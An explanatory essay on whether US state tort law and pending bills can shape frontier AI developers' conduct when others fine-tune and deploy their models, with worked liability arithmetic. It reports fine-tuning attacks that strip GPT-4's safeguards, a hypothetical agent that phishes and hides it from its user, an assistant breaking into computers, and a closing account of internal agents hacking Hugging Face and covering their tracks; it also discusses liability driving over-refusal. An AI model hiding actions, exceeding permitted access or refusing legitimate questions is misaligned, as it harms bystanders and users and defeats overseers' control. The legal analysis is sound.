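# Can state liability law change how frontier AI developers behave when others modify and deploy their models?

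## How a model reaches the person it harms, and what tort law asks

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue whoever is legally responsible and collect money, known as damages. In the United States it is mostly state law, so the country has fifty closely related bodies of tort law, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. Judges built up this law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. With little regulation of AI models in force, tort law largely determines who pays when a model causes harm.

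Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them can make a company more careful. It is an open question whether this happens with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes often set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training). Their models often pass through other companies before they harm anyone. Each of those companies may change the model, and each is another party a court could hold responsible.

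### From training to harm

The chain begins with a base model, the general-purpose model as its developer first trains and releases it. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on new data, usually far less of it. It can give the model a specialist skill or remove a refusal that the developer trained in. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a modifier, and the result is a derivative model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for modifiers and also for companies that leave the weights alone and build software around the model, such as software that lets it act as an agent. Hosts such as Hugging Face or Amazon Bedrock make models available to other companies. A deployer puts a model into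 use, for itself or for customers, and a user gives it instructions. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a store for applications based on them.

Many people modify models because it costs little. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. But there are few confirmed cases in which a modification led to concrete harm, perhaps partly because the causal link is so hard to prove.

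Suppose company B trains a base model, and start-up F fine-tunes it into a programming assistant. Business D deploys F's version in a product for its customers. User U, one of those customers, gets it to write malicious software, which wrecks the computers of someone who has never dealt with any of them. U is plainly at fault, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The victim's lawyer will then look for someone further up the chain who has money, and B probably has the most.

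### What the developer can still see and change

How much B can do about F, D and U depends on how it released the model. In the most cautious common arrangement, B keeps the weights and provides access through its own website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the controls this gives B: scanning requests for suspicious patterns, demanding proof of age or professional identity, retraining the model when a flaw comes to light, and cutting off users. These controls are imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although the best-defended models took longer and more sophisticated attacks.

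B can also let F fine-tune the model through the API. F supplies the training data, but B keeps control of the derivative model, so B can look for attempts to remove safeguards and withdraw access if it finds one, though it may miss some. In an experiment that Williams and colleagues recount, Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API until it would act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of their data and the filters on inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and commonly used, as Qi and colleagues found. F may know little about how B built the model, and with only API access it may struggle to repair any damage.

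With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or alter them on their own machines. B then sees no requests and cannot correct or recall copies already in circulation. F may have had no contact with B. (Developers also use arrangements in between, such as giving a model only to vetted companies and researchers.) A stranger who holds B responsible may also find it hard to prove that B's model, and not another company's, wrote the malicious software, because B lacks the logs an API can keep of who used the model and for what.

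### What the stranger has to prove

Suppose the stranger sues B for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claim succeeds only if all five elements are present: duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage.

The general rule is that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care to the people it foreseeably endangers, even without a contract. B therefore cannot avoid the duty by arguing that it never dealt with the injured person. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss and for emotional injury. Judges can also rule on public policy grounds that no duty exists in a whole class of cases. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to find out whether their customers hold a valid driving licence. A judge who thought B resembled a car dealer could end the case before a jury heard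 it.

Breach means that B fell short of reasonable care. The parties will argue about how likely the harm was, how bad it could have been and what a further safeguard would have cost. Courts also give weight to industry practice. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, failure to follow common safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, and violation of a safety statute can be conclusive. They say compliance with regulations is ordinarily evidence of care but not a complete defence. In B's case, the parties might dispute whether B ever tested its safeguards against fine-tuning.

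Cause in fact is hard to prove. The stranger must show that the harm would not have happened but for B's carelessness, and showing that B's model wrote the software is not enough. If B's fault was too little testing, the stranger must show that more testing would have led B to hold the model back, or to add a safeguard that would have survived F's fine-tuning and stopped U. Ramakrishnan expects courts to ease this burden where the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they have done before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Nobody yet knows how far judges will extend that reasoning to a causal chain with three other actors.

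Proximate cause is the test of whether the harm is closely enough connected to B's conduct for B to be held liable. U's crime matters here, and F's alterations may too, because a later act can count as an intervening cause that breaks the legal link. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse breaks the link if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Frontier developers openly acknowledge that people may misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that was entirely foreseeable.

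The last element is damage of a kind that courts compensate, such as wrecked computers. Election interference mostly does not qualify, because it rarely injures an identifiable person or damages their property.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The stranger's lawyer would like to add a claim in product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. The trial would then focus more on the model and its defects than on what B's staff did. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, counts this as a strength because the practices of AI developers are often opaque. Another essay in the legal journal Lawfare argues for negligence instead, because focusing on the product lets engineers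 distance themselves from harm they caused. In court, the two approaches differ less than this disagreement suggests. A common test for a defective design weighs its risks against its usefulness, much as a negligence jury would. Other parts of product liability are stricter, and the mixture differs from state to state.

Courts have also not settled whether a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical one. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida held that an AI chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. The parties have since agreed to settle. In 2023, a California judge had held that social media platforms were not products, though she let the negligence claims continue. Product liability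 also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. If a thief steals the weights from B's servers, or a model does harm while B is using it only internally, the stranger must rely on negligence instead.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the stranger would have to prove causation and damage but not breach. Courts reserve this standard mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession.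 That would weaken the stranger's case if F had downloaded B's weights.

Each state answers these questions for itself, so B could be liable in one state but not in another on the same facts. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of state law carry great weight in court, approved a project to derive principles for AI harm from existing doctrine. California has already barred defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in other states that take different approaches. Some, including bills in Illinois and New York, would treat AI systems as products. Some would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and some would give companies that follow recognised risk-management practices a safe harbour, or protection from liability.

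### When a precaution pays

Whichever standard applies, its effect on B's behaviour depends on what B expects to pay. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create, assuming that the parties are risk-neutral and that courts cost nothing to run. Under those assumptions, B can make its choice by multiplying the probability of having to pay damages by their amount.

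Suppose a precaution would cost B $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. Society would save $10 million a year at a cost of $4 million, so B ought to take the precaution.

B itself would save less, because it expects to bear only part of any loss. Suppose that, if the harm occurs, there is a 50% chance that a court holds B liable, and that B would then pay 30% of the loss, with the rest falling on F, D, U or the victims. (The rules for dividing damages vary by state.) B then expects to bear 50% × 30% = 15% of any loss. The precaution would save B 15% of $10 million, or $1.5 million, but cost it $4 million. If B cared only about money, it would not take the precaution.

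The precaution pays for B when

(fall in probability) × (loss) × (chance of liability) × (share of loss paid) ≥ (cost of precaution).

With these figures, $10 million times the share of the loss B expects to bear must be at least $4 million, so B must expect to bear at least 40% of the loss.

| Chance of liability | Share of loss paid | Part B expects to bear | B's yearly saving | Worth $4 million? |
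|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15% | $1.5 million | No |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | $3 million | No |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | $4 million | Just |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | $5 million | Yes |

The second row shows that if B never pays more than 30% of the loss, even the certainty of being held liable is not enough to make it buy the precaution.

The 40% threshold depends on the precaution not changing B's chance of losing in court once the harm has happened. That assumption fits strict liability better than negligence, under which the precaution might change that chance. If courts always recognised the precaution and cleared any company that took it, B would compare expected damages of $3 million without the precaution (15% of $20 million) with none if it took it, and the threshold would drop from 40% to 20%. B, at 15%, would still fall short, even with courts more reliable than real ones.

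The 50% chance of liability has to account for the possibility that the victim never learns an AI model was involved. Most claims that do reach a lawyer end in settlement, and a final judgment can take years. Legal fees, which B pays even when it wins, raise its expected bill, as do punitive damages, which courts can add to compensation when a company was reckless.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes how carefully people do something from whether they do it at all, such as how fast they drive from whether they drive. After B has taken its precaution, $10 million a year of expected harm remains. Under full strict liability, B would bear that cost, and would do better not to release the model if releasing it earned B less than that. Under negligence, a careful B would normally owe nothing for the remaining harm.

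People disagree about whether state liability can change how a company like B behaves because they answer four questions differently, and each answer affects this calculation. Can courts assign B a definite and sufficient share of the responsibility when F, D and U have all acted after it? Do companies, in AI and in other industries, spend more on safety when they expect to pay more for harm? What happens to the incentive when the loss is larger than everything B owns? Can a single state's courts and statutes bind a developer whose offices, computers and customers are mostly in other states or abroad?

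## The case for holding developers liable without proof of fault

In the running example, B expects to bear only 15% of any loss, partly because the stranger may fail to prove that B was careless. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for strict liability since early 2024, when he published *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He has also helped design a bill in Rhode Island.

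### What a negligence trial leaves out

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from a standard idea in economics. Training and releasing a frontier model creates risks for people who have no dealings with the developer, and a company that does not pay for such risks will take too many of them. Customers who are harmed can move to a competitor, but strangers have no such leverage. The textbook remedy is to make the company pay. A tax does this well for carbon emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount of risk, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. For AI, by contrast, Weil thinks nobody could set a sensible tax on each decision a developer makes, but victims will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system and the companies behind it.

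Negligence law also makes companies pay, but only when the victim can point to a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts in AI cases to be similarly narrow, checking whether the developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a capable model before anyone knew how to control it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the usual testing before a release, and that someone then gets around the safeguards and runs a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely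 to hold.

If he is right, negligence law has little effect on two of B's most important choices: whether to release the model at all, and how much to spend on safety research that no court would demand. Suppose B has adopted every established precaution and $10 million a year of expected harm remains. A research programme costing $3 million a year would produce a new safeguard that cuts expected harm to $4 million a year. No jury would call B careless for failing to invent something, so the programme would save B nothing in damages under a perfectly applied negligence rule, but $6 million a year under full strict liability.

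A safety method that one developer discovers may also protect other developers' customers, but that wider benefit doesn't lower the first developer's own legal bills. Weil therefore expects companies to spend too little on such research even under strict liability, and he would add prizes and subsidies for it.

The point about release is more contested. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury could find the release itself careless. If courts accepted Ramakrishnan's view, strict liability would add less to existing law, though victims would still have to prove that the release was careless.

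Weil would establish strict liability by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours this approach, because AI's creators acknowledge that they do not know what their technology can do. However, judges rarely extend that category, and Weil would prefer legislatures to act. He points out that companies respond to the liability they expect, and a statute can make that liability clear before anyone has been hurt.

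### Rhode Island's first bill

Weil helped to design Rhode Island's S 358, which is much narrower than his general argument. Its House counterpart was H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025).

H 5224 would apply to a "covered model", which means one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also qualifies if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Smaller adaptations count as derivatives of the original, and the original developer remains responsible for them. F's programming assistant would almost certainly be a derivative, so B would be liable and F would not. (The definitions leave a gap. Fine-tuning that costs $5 million is too cheap to create a new covered model, but the limit for a fine-tuned derivative is $1 million.)

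To recover from B, the stranger would have to be a non-user with an injury of the kind that negligence law compensates, and would have to prove that the model caused it, both in fact and proximately. Claims for defamation are excluded. The remaining conditions concern how the model and the people using it behaved:

- The model's conduct would have amounted to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done the same thing.
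- Neither the user nor any intermediary that fine-tuned, scaffolded or otherwise modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. (Scaffolding is the software that, for example, lets a model act as an agent.)

Under this claim, B can be liable for the model's conduct even if B was careful. Similarly, an employer is liable for a worker's negligence on the job, however carefully the employer chose and supervised the worker.

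Some torts and crimes depend on a state of mind. Theft, for example, requires intent. Under H 5224, if a jury would infer intent from a human's actions, it must presume that a model that acted similarly also had intent, unless B persuades the jury otherwise. B could not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

B would also have two defences. First, it would escape strict liability if it proved that the model had met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. For example, the developer of a diagnostic model would not have to pay if the model missed a rare disease that a competent doctor would also have missed, even though a better model might have saved the patient. The second defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which a model falls short of what the user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a human. Both defences overlap with the first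 condition, under which a claim based on blameless conduct should already fail.

Weil illustrates the bill's purpose with an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has done nothing wrong. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and would have prevented the theft, but such a precaution may not exist. The bill would remove that requirement.

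### Who would pay in the running example

In the original example, U wanted malicious software, so the stranger's claim under H 5224 fails and only the ordinary claims remain. The bill would also exclude the scam in Weil's OpenAI example for the same reason. The sponsors intended this limit. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Senator Victoria Gu described the bill as narrowly focused on accidental harms.

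Now suppose U asks the assistant to speed up a slow program, and the assistant breaks into the stranger's computers to use their processing power and wrecks them. A human who did that would have committed a crime. If neither U nor F could reasonably have anticipated this, B is liable even if it tested the model thoroughly. But B is no longer strictly liable if F's fine-tuning removed a safeguard and F could have foreseen the result. Nor is B strictly liable if D modified the model or built scaffolding around it and could have foreseen the result. If D merely resold F's version, D's position is less clear, because the bill does not define "user".

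The effect on B's decision depends on how much of the risk comes from accidents of this kind. In section one's example, B would buy the $4 million precaution only if it bore at least 40% of the loss. Suppose B would bear 80% of the loss from accidents that H 5224 covers, because the stranger need not prove carelessness and no one else is at fault to share the loss. B still bears 15% of other losses. If accidents make up a quarter of the harm the precaution would prevent, B bears about 31% overall and does not buy it. B would buy it only if accidents made up at least about 38% of that harm.

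### The 2026 version

Representative Lauren Carson, the first-named sponsor of H 5224, introduced a revised bill, H 8052, the following year. The revised bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), keeps the comparison with human conduct but changes much of the rest.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Very large models and their derivatives | Any AI system |
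| Who can claim | Non-users only | Users and non-users |
| Who is a developer | The initial trainer, or a company that fine-tunes on a very large scale | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
| What a user or modifier must have done for the developer to escape | Intended the conduct, or been able reasonably to anticipate it | Intended the conduct, or caused it through negligence |
| What the defences defeat | The strict liability claim | Any liability, including under common law and existing statutes |

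The change to the fourth row removes a weakness in the first bill. Suppose F tests its assistant carefully and knows that a small risk of misbehaviour remains. If that misbehaviour then harms someone, F could reasonably have anticipated it, so B would escape strict liability under H 5224. But F was not negligent, so the victim might recover from nobody, which is the problem the bill was supposed to solve. B could even improve its position by warning F about every possible misbehaviour. Under H 8052, a warning would help B only if F then acted carelessly.

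Because F fine-tunes, it would also be a developer, and both F and B could be liable for an accident even if neither was at fault. H 8052 has no rule for dividing the damages between them. A start-up with few assets would face the same strict liability as a frontier developer, and B would have another company to share the loss with.

The drafting makes even this uncertain. H 8052 defines fine-tuning as adjusting a "covered model" or its derivative and uses the same terms in both defences, but never defines them. A judge might conclude that they are left over from the 2025 text and mean any AI system. If the judge instead gave them their 2025 meaning, a company that trained a small model would be strictly liable but could not use B's defences.

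The broader defences could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose U splits the malicious program into harmless-looking pieces and asks for them one at a time. A careful human programmer might have written every piece, so B could argue that the model met the human standard. If the court agreed, the stranger would lose the negligence claim as well, even with proof that B had skipped its safety tests. The 2025 bill would not have affected the negligence claim.

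H 5224 went to the House Judiciary Committee on January 29, 2025, and H 8052 went to the same committee on February 27, 2026. The published text of H 8052 lists no later action. H 8052 would create the same section of state law as H 5224, so the 2025 bill presumably did not pass.

### New York and the two model bills

New York's Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act, A 8833, closely follows the first Rhode Island bill. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), it also focuses on non-users and large models costing over $100 million, excludes conduct that a user or modifier intended or could have anticipated, and allows the same two defences. Unlike the Rhode Island bill, it counts only the company that performs the initial training as a developer, according to the text published by the New York State Legislature, so even a company that fine-tunes on a huge scale would not be one.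 The bill dates from June 2025 and went to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee on January 7, 2026, the last action BillTrack50 lists.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The first, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers much rarer events than the Rhode Island bills but has no exclusion for misuse. It would apply to events that cause at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage above $1 billion in twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous by statute, so judges would not have to extend the existing category to include it.

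Under this bill, every frontier developer in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. That developer could then seek contribution from the others in proportion to each one's share in causing the harm. Companies that only build on, host or deploy a model would be exempt from liability under the bill if no frontier developer controls them, though other laws would still apply. For open-weight models, developers would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

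The wrecked computers in the running example are far too small a loss to qualify. But if U's program spread and did $2 billion of damage, B would be strictly liable even though U acted deliberately, while F and D would owe nothing under the bill. B might still argue that U's crime broke the causal link, since the bill excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. If that argument failed, B would expect to bear the whole loss, up to what it could pay. That would give B a far stronger incentive than anything in the Rhode Island bills, but only to prevent disasters.

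The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover ordinary injuries too. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Victims would still have to show that the model was defective, so B's precautions would matter. Courts would consider, among other things, whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning. If a developer failed to keep records of its testing, a court could count that against the developer.

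Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. The stranger could therefore sue D, which may be easier to identify than B, and D could seek contribution from B. Courts would divide the loss partly by who had access to information about the model's risks, which would tend to increase B's share.

B could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. This would be hard because routine fine-tuning does not count as substantial alteration, and neither does any change B should have known its release would make possible. F turned a general model into a programming assistant, which looks routine. Because B has the burden of proof, missing evidence about what F did would hurt B rather than the stranger.

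Both model bills also restrict indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. The Future of Life Institute claims that frontier developers routinely use these clauses to shift liability to companies that have little ability to test the models. Suppose a new statute raised B's expected share of the loss from 15% to 50%, enough to make the $4 million precaution worthwhile. If F had promised to reimburse half of whatever B paid, and had the money, B's share would fall to 25% and B would not take the precaution. Under the product bill, no company in the value chain could make that promise to a frontier developer. The catastrophic-harm bill's ban is broader and covers promises by anyone who is not a frontier developer. Read literally, it would void liability insurance, since an insurer makes such a promise. This is presumably a drafting mistake, and it would defeat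 Weil's proposal to require developers of dangerous models to carry insurance so that a cautious insurer has a say in whether they release them.

### When most of the benefits go to other people

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model does without being paid for much of the good. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially serious for general-purpose models, because their benefits spread widely. Suppose that releasing a model would earn B $8 million a year and bring $50 million a year of benefits to people who pay B nothing, such as patients whose doctors learn from research done with it. Suppose also that $10 million a year of expected harm remains after every sensible precaution. Society would gain $48 million a year from the release. Under full strict liability B would lose $2 million a year, so it would not release the model. Under negligence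 a careful B would normally release it.

Weil replies that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of exempting developers from liability for the harm. In the example, a subsidy of just over $2 million would be enough. Shavell also prefers strict liability combined with subsidies in principle. Weil adds that an exemption makes sense only if liability would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduced the harm, and if there is no better way to reward those benefits. He expects many developers to find precautions that make their models safer without making them much less useful.

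The reply is sound in theory, but someone has to fund the subsidy and direct it to the right activity. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to stop a developer from making its model refuse useful but risky requests. Weil writes that strict liability would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the expected benefits, but this is true only if the developer or its paying customers receive enough of those benefits.

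How much the objection matters depends on the bill. Rhode Island's human-standard defence would protect the developer of a diagnostic model that gives a reasonable but mistaken answer, so the developer would have less reason to make the model refuse medical questions. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that strict liability limited to clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, because a serious malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. The catastrophic-harm bill has no such limit. Suppose B releases a model that helps thousands of companies repair weaknesses in their software, and a criminal uses it to cause a billion-dollar blackout. B could be liable for the entire blackout, even if the model had prevented several others.

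## The case for ordinary negligence and product law

In a negligence case, a jury could count the blackouts that B's model prevented as well as the one it helped to cause. This is a main reason Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would keep negligence as the basis of developers' liability. He says more scholars want to replace negligence than to defend it. But most of their proposals predate powerful general-purpose models and usually use self-driving cars and medical devices as examples. The developer of a driving system mainly has to think about driving, whereas B's model can write code, discuss a diagnosis and run a business. B therefore cannot foresee most of the ways people will misuse or alter it, and would struggle to insure against them.

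### Whose care the court judges

A negligence claim does not require a sale or a defect. Ramakrishnan values this breadth because a model can cause harm in several ways, some of which product liability would not cover.

One route to liability is through a developer's internal use of its own models. Developers run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. If such a model escaped and damaged a stranger's computers, the court would judge how well the developer had contained and monitored it.

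Another is theft. If a foreign intelligence service copies B's weights and uses them in an attack, the service is the obvious wrongdoer, but a court could still consider whether B took reasonable care to protect the weights from outsiders and its own staff.

B can also be careless by supplying a sound model to a dangerous user. Suppose B gives a company special access to a model that finds weaknesses in software, despite strong signs that the company sells what it finds to criminals. The model works as intended, so a claim based on a defect would probably fail. If D had chosen the customer without B's knowledge, the court would look mainly at how careful D was.

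If B releases the model's weights openly, most of its chances to be careful come before the release. The court would consider what B had tested, whether it had accounted for fine-tuning by others, and whether it should have released the weights at all. F would be responsible for the care it took with its own copy.

Ramakrishnan adds an example in which a developer gives its newest model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay too, and he thinks the developer might then stop supplying models for such work.

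### Small decisions about useful answers

Benefits that B does not capture also matter for decisions much smaller than whether to release a model. For example, B has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an overdose, but a few may want to harm themselves. If B had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, B would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

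Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely because its model taught well.

Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line needed to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, as its supporters might propose. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is unclear whether a model that finds weaknesses in complicated code would, or one that finds them only in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh the risks of release against the reasons for it, which a court would do anyway in a negligence case.

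He rejects the view that developers should pay nothing when others misuse their models, but he does not say how much they should pay. He suggests that judges may often need to dismiss such claims early to protect useful capabilities. Early dismissals would also weaken developers' incentive to take care. If judges dismissed half of the claims that B would otherwise lose, B's expected share of the loss in the running example would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

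### Two repairs, and the alternative in product law

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law has gaps. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer's claim would probably fail, because developers probably owe no duty of care when the only loss is money. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Rhode Island's bills also compare an AI's conduct with a person's, but under his proposal the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

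His other fix makes carelessness easier to prove. Under a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if that behaviour was clearly wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. In the accident where U asks the assistant to speed up a program and the assistant breaks into the stranger's computers, the weaker version would let the stranger get the question of B's care to a jury without an expert witness or any of B's records. Ramakrishnan admits that this brings negligence closer to strict liability. Unlike under strict liability, B could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

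Product liability could fill part of both gaps. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers can legitimately expect, so an agent that defrauds its customers would presumably be defective. Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products, but besides the routes product law misses, he worries that it would focus jurors on the finished model rather than the company's procedures, and on consumers' interests over everyone else's.

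Plaintiffs can claim both negligence and strict product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both claims on two grounds, defective design and failure to warn. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims could still go ahead.

### Proving what reasonable care required

B's precautions are likely to be at issue whichever claim the stranger brings. The table shows how each side might use the main kinds of evidence in the running example.

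| Evidence | The stranger's argument | B's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Other frontier developers run a test that B skipped | Developers' practices are too new and varied to form a custom |
| B's published safety framework | B promised a precaution and did not take it | The promise went beyond reasonable care |
| B's test results | B knew that fine-tuning could remove the safeguard | The test did not resemble real use |
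| A safety statute | B broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The rule has a different purpose |

B's answer in the last row matters because breaking a statute is powerful evidence of negligence when the statute was designed to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. A missed filing deadline would be much weaker evidence of negligence than a missing safeguard.

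In a safety framework, a developer describes the dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose such precautions. Suppose B promises in its framework to fine-tune a copy of each new model before release, to see whether its safeguards against writing malicious software survive, and to hold the model back if they don't. The safeguards fail the test, but B releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. F's fine-tuning then removes the safeguards, and U gets the program that wrecks the stranger's computers.

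B would have trouble arguing that the precaution was impractical or the misuse unforeseeable after promising in its published framework to take that precaution. The framework would also help the stranger prove cause in fact without guessing what B would have done after a failed test, because B had already committed to holding the model back. The test result would show that B knew of the danger, and Ramakrishnan notes that a developer's knowledge of a very significant risk might justify punitive damages. But the framework is not law, and a jury could still decide that B had a good reason to depart from it.

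Plaintiffs already make similar allegations. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. Ramakrishnan reports no court ruling on whether that happened.

### California's AB 316

California settled one small question about these claims with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any defendant, regardless of size, who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which includes B, F, D and U. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so it includes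 a small company's chatbot as well as a frontier model. A company that only hosts the weights may fall outside the law, unless a court decides that hosting counts as use.

These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows them to raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of any other person or entity. For B, the results are roughly as follows.

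| B's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The model acted by itself, so B is not responsible | No |
| B's model did not write the malicious software | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen what the model would do | Yes |
| F removed the safeguard | Yes |
| U committed the crime | Yes |

The first and third arguments may be hard to separate in practice. A developer whose model does something bizarre will want to explain that the behaviour emerged from training and that no engineer could have predicted it. That is evidence about foreseeability, but it also comes close to blaming the model. Judges will have to decide how far a developer can take this explanation.

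The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the original bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI's behaviour. Late in the legislative process, in September 2025, the Senate added the list of permitted defences to clarify what defendants could still present, according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

AB 316 probably changes few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives no example of a defendant who had won with the argument the law forbids, though it describes one who lost. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount that did not exist, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Plaintiffs in California must still prove every element of their claims,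 and B may still blame everyone who acted after it, so the 15% of the loss that B expects to bear hardly changes. The law should matter most when the defendant has no one else to blame.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI came close to that position in July 2026. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model internally with their safety refusals reduced, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The models' agents got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, which cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

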